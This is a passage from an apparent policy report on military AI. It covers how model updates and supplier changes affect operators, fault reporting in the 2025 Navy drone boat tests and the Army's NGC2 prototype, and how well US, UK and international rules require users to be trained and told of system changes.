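No one has published an estimate for retraining. The 30 days run from a model's release to its use, so how often users must relearn the system depends on how often suppliers release a new model. The operator in the first section reviews 20 recommendations a day from a system that errs once in 1,000. If a new version arrived every month, she would see about 420 recommendations from each, with roughly a two-in-three chance that none of them was wrong. Experience would teach her almost nothing about the current version's errors,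 so she would depend on testers to find them and tell her.

### Making frequent change easier to handle

Model-neutral software sends every request through a common interface, and a small adapter translates it for the installed model. Replacing the model then means replacing the adapter, while the maps, databases and menus stay the same. The January strategy calls for this kind of design, with modular interfaces and parts that the department can replace "at commercial velocity" without help from the main contractor.

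The Pentagon also wants several suppliers at once. "I want all of them," said Emil Michael, the official who led the talks with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In June a presidential memorandum called for bringing in rival suppliers quickly so that none becomes a choke point, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This is a sound way to prepare for losing a supplier, but an analyst who switches between four models has to learn four sets of errors. Kahn's comment to the BBC that "these things are not just plug and play" applies even to software designed to be plug and play, because an adapter translates the format of a request but doesn't change the model's judgment. A unit that wants to be model-neutral in practice therefore needs tested prompts for each model, and a file of its own past cases, with the right answers, to run on any new model.

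In a staged release, a new version reaches a few users before the rest. A headquarters with 1,000 analysts might run one like this.

1. For a week, the software sends 2,000 real requests to both models but shows analysts only the old one's answers. The two disagree on 300. Staff review those 300, which takes 25 hours, and find 120 where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Those 120 are the raw material for the change notice.
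2. For two weeks, 50 analysts who are not supporting a current operation use the new version, with the notice in hand, and report anything odd.
3. In the fourth week everyone else changes over, and the old version stays installed.

The plan takes four weeks, so it would just fit the 30-day target if security approval took no time. It also would not detect cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

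If the military keeps the old version, it can return to that version, which engineers call a rollback. A rollback only works if somebody has decided in advance what triggers it and who may order it. For example, the duty officer might be allowed to order one after three wrong target labels in a shift. Users need to be told about the rollback too, since some will already have adjusted to the new version.

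The ban on Claude meant the Pentagon could not return to it after the deadline, however badly a replacement performed. But the Pentagon had seven months before then in which it could run Claude and its successors side by side, an opportunity most organisations lack when a supplier fails them. It is not publicly known whether any command used that time to compare the models.

The Air Force has asked industry for tools that go further. DefenseScoop's *Air Force provides more details about plans for ‘battle management’ of AI* reports that a February 2024 amendment to one of the service's research requests calls for software that lets operators "dynamically read, update, and delete models" on drones and other platforms, even while these are moving. In the amendment's example, the weather changes and a drone's object detector starts to fail. An "AI Interface Officer" in a forward tent notices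 the drift, an "AI Safety Officer" weighs the risk to the mission, and the two arrange with remote staff to send the drone another model at 1500 hours. The tools should show the tradeoffs of each choice, since a more accurate model may take longer to train and test. They should also track which model each platform is carrying.

That last feature is the least ambitious and probably the most useful, because an officer who can look up the version on each drone can at least ask what is known about it. The other features are further off. The document says that research on detecting drift "is still in its infancy", and as a request for proposals, it shows what the Air Force wanted rather than what works. Replacing a model in flight also leaves very little time to tell the people who will act on its output. If the detector changes at 1500, the analyst watching the video at 1501 needs to know, and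 so does the officer who receives her report.

### When to change and when to hold still

"Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the strategy came out, according to ExecutiveGov. Replacing models quickly has practical benefits. An enemy may field the newest models within days of release. Old versions become outdated and keep their security holes until someone replaces them. Delay also hurts users when the new model is better. The staff who went back to Excel worked more slowly while they waited for a replacement.

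In some kinds of work, people can adopt new models as fast as suppliers release them. A programmer who gets bad code from an unfamiliar model usually finds out when the tests fail, and loses a few hours. Targeting is different because errors in a target file can stay hidden until after the strike.

The earlier vehicle classifier example shows roughly how much an update can set back that second kind of work. Compared with the old version, the new one led the team to ten fewer correct answers per 100 images while the operator didn't know about the change, and half an answer more once she knew exactly what had changed. If learning takes two weeks, the team needs another 40 weeks to make up the loss, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced that version. A good notice sharply reduces the loss, and a bigger improvement would make it up sooner. But if improvements are small and operators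 learn slowly, a unit that accepts every release may never use one long enough to make up the loss.

This is a strong argument for holding the version fixed during an operation. The crew then fights with the system it trained on, the test results still apply, and the commander has one less thing to ask about. But an operation can last for months. US forces were still using Claude against Iran seven months after the first strikes, and a freeze that long would have left them with an old model and its known faults. Freezing the version for a planned phase, such as the opening days of a campaign, is more practical. Changes can then be made when crews rotate, since the incoming crew can train on the new version before arriving.

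Exceptions seem necessary for a security hole that the enemy can exploit and for a fault that is getting people killed, since these may be too urgent to wait. Even then, it is often safer to switch off the affected function and use the manual procedure than to install a new version overnight, provided the unit has practised that procedure. The commander should make that choice because she, unlike the supplier, knows what the unit will be doing the next morning.

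## Fault reports on Navy drone boats and Army command software

A commander can freeze, replace or switch off a faulty system only if she hears about the fault. In 2025, US sailors testing drone boats and an Army official reviewing new command software each reported serious faults in writing. The official's job included approving the software's security, but the sailors could apparently only warn. Neither service published its report. Journalists obtained both, and the public accounts quote only parts of them.

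### Five months of drone boat tests

The Navy wants drone boats that can move in swarms without a person steering each one. BlackSea Technologies and Saronic built boats for the Navy's 2025 tests, and Anduril and L3Harris supplied autonomy software, which steers a boat and chooses its route. The boats relied heavily on the Starlink satellite network. Problems occurred in five consecutive months.

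| 2025 | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Network connections faltered when many boats and aerial drones shared them | A Navy report recorded the limits |
| May | Boats rejected their inputs and stopped | Crews towed them in overnight, and four sailors wrote a warning |
| 23 June | A drone boat under tow accelerated and capsized the boat towing it | The test group paused to review safety |
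| July | A drone boat ran into another that had stalled | The Pentagon paused a software contract |
| August | A worldwide Starlink outage left boats adrift | Operations halted |

The strongest warning came from the May exercise, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal described the incident that November, in a passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

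The designers probably meant idling as a precaution, and it is a good one for a single boat with a fault in open water, but a stopped boat is an obstacle to other vessels nearby. In July, according to Reuters, officials were still working on a software glitch in a stalled boat when another drone boat struck its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Operators therefore need to know what makes a boat stop, whether the other boats can detect that it has stopped, and how to halt them if they can't.

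After the May exercise, four sailors warned in a routine follow-up report of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances (Anduril Industries)". They wanted the software configuration corrected and vetted immediately, and saw "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if it was not. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, which may well be true, but the sailors were warning about the next exercise.

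According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats ashore and that the fault was fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear. This is a fair defence of testing, since a stranded boat does far less harm in an exercise than in a battle. However, the reply does not address the sailors' complaint that company representatives had misguided the military. The quoted words do not include what the representatives said, so the complaint could refer to a false assurance or an honest mistake.

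Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor in *Anduril CEO* that disrupting an industry makes people "grumpy" and that they look for ways to knock a newcomer down. The sailors wrote their warning months before the press saw it, in a report that the Navy routinely requires, although established contractors may have enjoyed the bad publicity.

The sailors had asked for a correction and a check of that correction. Anduril says the correction was made. There is no public account of a check, or of whether anyone told the four sailors about either.

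### The towed boat and the lost connection

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command". The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

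The test group immediately held a safety stand-down, a pause for everyone involved to review what happened, and began adding safety procedures. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. Two months later, one unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the capsizing and the July collision came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

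A towing crew can protect itself without knowing which program sent the command. A rule requiring someone to physically disable the engine before anyone attaches a tow line would guard against both a software fault and an accidental input. The Navy may have adopted such a rule, but it has not described its new procedures.

People at the scene stopped an exercise themselves, but stopping a supplier took someone higher up. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. The office gave no reason, though the timing suggests that it suspected L3Harris's software. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

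The network trouble shows that a written report may change little. After the April tests, the Navy recorded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to TechRadar's *A Starlink outage left dozens of unmanned US Navy vessels stranded*. The radios and a second network, from Viasat, also had problems. In August, a global Starlink outage left the boats bobbing off California, Jeans (2026) reported the following April in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*.

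The April report did not predict the outage, because an overloaded network and a dead one are different faults. But both call for much the same preparation, including a second connection that works and a practised drill for losing contact with every boat at once. It is unclear whether the crews in August had seen the April findings. The Navy's public messages were more positive, and in April its drone boat procurement office called a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats "a major step forward".

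### The Army memo

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) replaces separate programs for artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions with applications that draw on the same pool of data. It also offers AI tools at every level from corps headquarters down to individual soldiers. In 2025 the Army began testing Anduril's version with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and Lockheed Martin's with the 25th in Hawaii.

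On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo about the early NGC2 prototype. The prototype had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was so likely to gain lasting, undetectable access, according to the memo, which The Sunday Guardian quotes from Reuters. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, lists among the findings that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log what users did, and several outside applications had serious vulnerabilities.

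These security flaws also make ordinary errors harder to trace. Suppose a target's position on the map shifts by 400 metres overnight. Without a log, staff can't tell whether an analyst corrected the position, a program garbled it or an intruder changed it. Even well-trained staff who notice the shift might not know which position to believe.

Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who in US government practice decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. Chiulli could presumably have withheld approval, but the exercises appear to have continued. In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill then before Congress would withhold half of the money for developing NGC2 until the Army secretary sent lawmakers a report on it.

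ExecutiveGov reported that by 1 October, less than four weeks after the memo, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, had said that the Army and the developer had triaged and mitigated the flaws. According to Particle, he said that most fixes took days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir, which also supplied software for the prototype, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

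Both companies may be right, and the memo may also have been accurate when Chiulli signed it. The rating covered the platform together with the applications running on it. The Army has not published a retest, so the claim that the flaws are fixed rests on statements by the Army and its suppliers.

Checking has become more regular since then. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that teams scan new software continuously, and that each application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. Army Cyber Command also assessed the system's defences during tests over the past year and gave its findings to the developers. These checks don't guarantee that soldiers hear about the results. A division commander needs to be told what a rating such as "very high risk" means in practice, for example that staff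 should keep real war plans off the prototype and confirm every fire mission by voice.

### Monthly exercises and soldiers' complaints

The Army developed NGC2 through frequent exercises. The 4th Infantry Division's series, called Ivy Sting, was to run every month from August 2025 to March 2026, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The schedule let developers regularly hear from users and change the software, but soldiers could then find that habits from the month before no longer worked.

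The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives in the third exercise. One piece of software was "not quite ready", although it had not been due until January. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the testing "massively successful" but said this did not mean it was perfect. This count is of limited use to the next unit, which needs to know which two objectives the division missed and what soldiers did instead.

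Army evaluators found that the radio and satellite links were resilient and effective in a later exercise, held in January and February 2026, but noted that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. In July, about 10,000 soldiers from the division took the system to the Mojave Desert for ten days. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), soldiers said they liked the live location tracking and some of the AI tools, but that connections failed fairly often, hardware overheated, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. A commander who had read only that the links were resilient and effective would have been badly prepared for the connection failures.

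Missing data may be the most dangerous of these faults because it is harder to notice than an overheated tablet. If a map leaves out a friendly patrol, the ground looks empty. Soldiers who know that the map can omit friendly units can check by radio before they fire.

Some soldiers cooled antennas by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. A workaround like this keeps a unit going but can also hide the fault, because once the antenna works again nobody feels an urgent need to report it. The Patriot crews' habit of putting launchers on standby was a similar workaround. Ellis described the T-shirts to reporters himself, so senior leaders at least knew about this fault.

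Contractors' engineers can hide faults in the same way. An engineer who sits beside a soldier and restarts a frozen program solves the problem but may leave no record of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army planned to have soldiers run the system largely on their own for the exercise in May 2026. That is a better test of what a unit will face in war, if someone records each failure the engineers would have fixed.

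The auditors found that user feedback leads to changes. After trials of an earlier set of network equipment, the Army's evaluators recommended stronger, waterproof kits, and lessons from tests fed into two revisions of the main document describing what NGC2 must do. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says that soldiers' comments let companies improve the system between and during events. It is less clear what response the soldiers received. General Christopher LaNeve said the Army would drop products that fell short, but officials did not name any, so a soldier who complained about an application may not learn the outcome until it is removed.

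The next units to receive NGC2 will have less time to learn it. I Corps headquarters is due to get the system later in 2026, and officials do not expect new units to need as long as the two test divisions did. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but the auditors found no detailed schedule for when each unit will receive the system, which makes it hard for units to plan their training. Ellis's division intends to spend the next year refining how it uses the system and sharing what it learns. The most useful thing it could share with I Corps would be a list of open faults, with the workaround for each.

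### What integrators must pass on

An integrator links the people who develop a system with the people who use it. The integrator can be a company engineer posted to a unit, an officer in a procurement office, or a mixed team. The Pentagon's preferred method for buying software already calls for small teams that include users, testers, developers and cybersecurity experts.

Integrators matter most when a fault comes from how products work together, because each supplier will mainly test its own. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that NGC2 now has 45 applications and more than 60 suppliers. That makes 990 possible pairs of applications, too many to test before every release. The integrator therefore has to test the pairs where an error could kill someone, such as the application that tracks friendly units and the one that sends fire missions.

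Users can help by describing a fault in a form that a developer can act on. "The boats ignored us" conveys the alarm but gives an engineer nowhere to start. An invented report on a night like the one in May might read:

> At 0115, nine of our 12 boats stopped within two minutes, a mile from the shipping lane. The screen showed "input rejected". On Monday the company's representative told us that the boats would hold position if this happened, but they drifted. We had loaded new route files at 0050. We restarted two boats by hand and towed seven. Until we know the cause, we will launch no more than three at a time, in daylight. Please tell Petty Officer Ruiz by Friday whether the files caused this, and what to do if it happens again.

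The sentence about Monday is easy to leave out, but it shows that the crew misunderstood the system and where the misunderstanding came from. The company can then correct what its representatives say as well as fix the code. The mention of the route files gives the engineers a likely cause to test first.

The integrator adds what the crew could not know, such as the software version and whether another unit has seen the same message. The developer then has to reply in words that the crew can use. For example, the developer could tell Ruiz that the files were written for a newer version of the software, that the company has repeated the launch successfully with 12 boats, and that any boat showing the message in future will drift until somebody restarts it. A reply such as "Resolved in release 5.1" would not help her at sea. The fault should stay open in the records until Ruiz confirms that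 she has the full explanation.

The integrator also needs some independence. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and gave Lockheed a supporting role. The company knows its software best, so its engineers will often find the cause of a fault fastest. But a unit that thinks the company has misled it, as the four sailors did, needs somebody else to report to.

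### Why people keep faults to themselves

Some of the pressure comes from deadlines. The Replicator programme, which was to buy thousands of drones for the Pentagon, was due to announce its first systems in the same month that Reuters reported the collision. Chiulli wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in July 2026 that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". He was referring to foreign enemies, but a captain who wants to delay a release by a week may conclude that the request would be refused. LaNeve's remark that failures in the desert were "good" should make reporting easier, especially if officers below him repeat it.

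Suppliers have a financial reason to dispute a fault report. Palantir's shares closed 7.5% lower on the Friday that news of the memo spread. The Army uses exercises to decide which products to keep, so a company can lose a contract because of a soldier's complaint. When a fault lies between two suppliers' products, each supplier can show that its own part meets the specification, and neither is contractually required to pay for the repair.

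Junior people may hesitate to contradict a general who has just called a test a success, or an officer whose promotion depends on a successful test. Writing together, in a report that already had a place for such comments, probably helped the four sailors. A unit can make it easier to report problems by asking every operator after each exercise, "What did the system do that you didn't expect?" Operators who answer are then following instructions rather than volunteering a complaint.

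The Navy has good reason to restrict a description of how to strand 30 drone boats, because it would be valuable to an enemy. But the restriction can also keep the description from the next crew, or from a supplier's engineers who lack clearance. The symptom and the response are often less sensitive than the cause. From a notice such as "Boats may stop without warning near others, so keep a tow boat within half a mile," a crew would know what to do, and an enemy would learn much less about how to cause the failure.

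### Protected reporting in aviation

When a warning stays within one organisation, others can repeat the same mistake, as happened in civil aviation in 1974. On 1 December that year, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

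In 1976 the US therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call them for details, then remove the names. They alert the authorities to urgent hazards and publish selected accounts in a monthly newsletter so that others can learn from the mistakes.

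The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, agrees not to use the reports against them. If it learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent earlier violation can lose it. These limits answer the common objection that protected reporting lets reckless people escape punishment.

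A version for military AI could collect reports from all the services and suppliers. Its analysts could then notice that two crews using different software had both seen boats stop without warning. They would need clearance to read classified reports, and the organisation running the scheme should be independent of the programmes it receives reports about, as NASA is. The Air Force has run a similar scheme for its own aircrews, with their identities protected.

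Removing names from reports would protect people less than it does in civil aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but only a few dozen people may have been on the water with those 30 boats, and their commander could easily guess who wrote a report. A force would also need an explicit rule against retaliation. The reports could not be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. NASA can issue an alert but cannot order a repair, so the military would still need a named person with the authority to fix each fault and a deadline for that person to respond.

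## What military rules require on training and updates

Existing rules rarely specify who must tell users that a system has changed, or by when. Most focus on training people and testing machines before a system enters service, with little on what users learn about later changes.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order rather than a law, but it binds every part of the department. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It therefore applies to Patriot in both its automatic and semi-automatic modes.

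The directive requires the services to certify that operators "have been trained in system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). They must also provide and periodically review training so that operators and commanders know how the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and where it falls short in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to the system. A Patriot crew trained to this standard in 2003 would have known that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

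The certification covers operators but not commanders. The directive also sets no interval for "periodically" and does not require a training review when the system changes. A service that reviews its course every three years seems to comply even if it has replaced the model several times between reviews.

The directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to provide "transparent feedback on system status". It should indicate, for example, which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown had lost track of this. The directive does not require the interface to show the model's version and the date of its last change, though this would be an obvious way to report the system's status.

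The provisions on retesting are stronger. Any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests must go through "appropriate" testing to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require more tests. If a new version's algorithms, missions or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, three senior officials must review it before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from this review, so Patriot would not normally need it.

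Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogramme a weapon's algorithms with new data. The directive does not require a similar check that operators can relearn the weapon as quickly.

It also doesn't require anyone to send retest results to the people who use the weapon. The closest requirement is that commanders of the major combat commands use weapons in a way consistent with their testing and operator training. If a new version behaves differently from the one the crew trained on, a commander who keeps using it as before is arguably breaking that rule, but she can't comply unless she knows about the change.

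The Department of Defense's definition of failure sensibly includes "faulty human-machine interaction" as a cause, so an integration failure would qualify. The services must monitor weapons in use and collect data from them, but the directive doesn't require operators to report faults or anyone to respond to their reports. Separate rules require US forces to report accidents that cause deaths, injuries or costly damage. A wrong label that an analyst catches in time would usually not be serious enough to report under those rules.

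### An overdue revision

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to help officials apply it. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense at the time found both additions useful and saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons in the revision.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 version is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have finished an update without publishing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*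 (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

The memorandum pushes for faster adoption and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, so the update may well loosen the rules. But the memorandum also leaves commanders at every level personally accountable for obligations it describes, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). These commanders have good reason to want a rule that they be told when a system changes, and the Pentagon could add one at a yearly review.

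### Why most decision-support software falls outside

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", along with unarmed platforms and cyber tools. It probably did not apply to Maven at Minab or to the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, because neither a map of possible targets nor a chatbot is a weapon. It also would not have covered the Navy's drone boats if they were unarmed during the tests.

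Whether the directive covers a piece of software can depend on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank them, so it would cover a vehicle classifier built into an armed drone. It probably would not cover the same classifier on an analyst's workstation, even though mistakes there could kill the same people.

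CSIS proposes treating the software that links sensors, analysts and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would be less of a burden than it sounds, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. A system such as Maven, in which people select the targets, would mainly face new requirements for training, interfaces and retesting. It would be hard to decide what counts as part of the weapon, since the false record in the Minab case came from a database that also serves many other purposes.

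A weapon can also change category without any change to its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use. If headquarters relaxes that policy, crews could be operating a fully autonomous weapon from the same screen. They would need a change notice as much as they would after a software release.

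Other rules apply to decision-support software, but the public ones do little to help its users. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new version anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear guidelines but does not supply them.

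A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, is more concrete. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software. They file this record with technical evidence for the people who assess risk. The reported provisions do not require anyone to tell an analyst when a different model starts summarising her reports.

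### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Department of Defense also has guidance for all kinds of AI in its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a collection of checklists and other aids that project teams can adapt. The toolkit's list of tasks for each stage of a system's life, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes several that would have helped in the cases described earlier. Teams should "ensure training of users is updated to remain operationally relevant". They should also watch for changes in the data and for people losing their skills, prepare a way to roll back a misbehaving system, and log near misses in a shared repository.

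The toolkit tells teams to have a procedure for rolling out updates, and its list includes the question "Will this involve risky system downtimes?" Operators need to know when a system will be unavailable, but an update can also make a classifier worse at dusk without taking it offline. The list has no similar question about what users will misjudge after the update. The toolkit also says that teams retiring a system should make the timetable clear to operational users. An operator could therefore expect a warning before her classifier is retired, but not before a new version replaces it.

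Most projects can ignore the toolkit without breaking a rule. It supports six tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the programme, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction". Weapons are an exception, because Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 plan for carrying out the tenets. But 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

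Few people are responsible for this work. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems during that time that collaboration would have eased. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, adds that the division's parent office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025 and now reports to the official in charge of research and engineering.

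The programme still exists, and GAO describes plans to collect lessons from its tools. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But the January AI strategy changed the emphasis by specifying that Responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. That settles an argument with companies such as Anthropic but does not help an operator who needs to know when a model fails.

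GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, so they would probably struggle to tell users where to report faults. Ten projects out of a reported 378 cannot represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned summary of GAO's report on the blog Bot Mutiny, describes two other replies that point to practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much of the work on targets takes place. The Air Force said suppliers' models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A unit without that information can still discover new failures by running its own cases, but it will struggle to explain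 them to its operators or predict where else they may occur.

### Testing people and AI together

A model that does well in its own test can still make a team perform worse, as the earlier experiments on updates showed. For weapons that need senior review, Directive 3000.09 addresses this by requiring officials to verify, before fielding, that the system's interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. "Demonstrated" should mean that someone has watched trained people use the system. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS might well have failed such a test.

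That requirement excludes Patriot, which is exempt from the review, and almost all decision-support software. The Pentagon's AI office has published separate guidance on testing people and AI as a team, which covers workload and trust as well as the model's accuracy. Following it would reveal many weaknesses, but the tests are difficult to repeat for each new version because operators are scarcer than test images and a crew that has already seen the test cases will do better the second time. For most updates, a short reliance drill built around the new failures is an easier substitute.

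The directive lets the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, decide what data to collect and which retests a changed weapon needs. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated other work. Testing continued because the services' own agencies carry out most of it, but fewer people now decide which changes need closer review, while the department is trying to release changes faster. The cut could affect training in particular, because the office's director was still drawing attention to the demands on Patriot's operators eight years after the shootdowns.

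Some of this authority may also move to a new command for robotic systems. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill for fiscal year 2027 would create the command and give it its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October it was unclear whether the final law would include the command. Its testers would be close to the people who use drones and could brief them quickly, but they would also work for an organisation whose purpose is to get drones into service.

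Congress has so far focused on keeping itself informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The next year's act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision gives operators a right to be told when those weapons change.

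### Britain, Europe and the Political Declaration

Britain's main rule, JSP 936 on dependable AI, covers more systems. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it applies to AI across defence, including software that only gives advice. Its first part is a mandatory directive that requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. Under these principles, the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of a system and its output. The ministry must also keep checking a system's reliability, particularly if it learns or moves to a new setting.

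This comes closer than the US rules to a duty to keep users' knowledge current, because someone who understood last month's model may not understand this month's. But the principles do not specify who must explain a new version or how soon, and an organisation could claim that a yearly course was enough to keep its users' understanding "appropriate".

The European Defence Agency coordinates defence projects among EU members. Its guidance on trustworthy AI deals with human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The agency cannot give orders to national forces, so the guidance is not binding until a government adopts it or writes it into a contract. The EU's AI Act does not set binding rules here either, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

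The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It has no legal force, but it covers decision-support systems and is unusually clear about who needs training. Under the declaration, states should train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, so that they understand its limits well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". States should also make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. The declaration does not require states to warn users about updates.

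| Instrument | Binding? | Who must be trained? | What triggers retraining or retesting? | Who must be told of an update? | Must users report faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Yes, within the department, for weapons | Operators and commanders; only operators need certifying | Any change can require retesting; training review is "periodic" | No duty to tell users; senior officials review major changes | No, but organisations must monitor |
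| Responsible AI Toolkit (US) | No | Users | New functions, data or risks call for a new assessment | Nobody named | No, but teams should log near misses |
| Defence acts for 2024 and 2025 (US), provisions on autonomous weapons | Yes, as law | Nobody | Nothing | Congress, if the directive itself changes | No |
| JSP 936 (UK), ethical principles | Yes, within defence | People who need to understand the system | Reliability checks continue as a system learns or moves to a new setting | Nobody named | Not in the principles; general safety rules apply |
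| European Defence Agency guidance | No | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments |
| Political Declaration | No | People who use AI or approve its use | Tests continue throughout a system's life | Nobody named | No |

### Too slow or too vague

Pentagon leaders mostly worry that rules will delay useful equipment. Their memorandum on defences against drones tells officials to treat delay itself as an operational risk. The secretary reissued it in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change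 creates a new risk". Avoiding delay is reasonable for a base that drones may attack next week. Operators would also spend much of their time in classrooms if every monthly model release required a new course.

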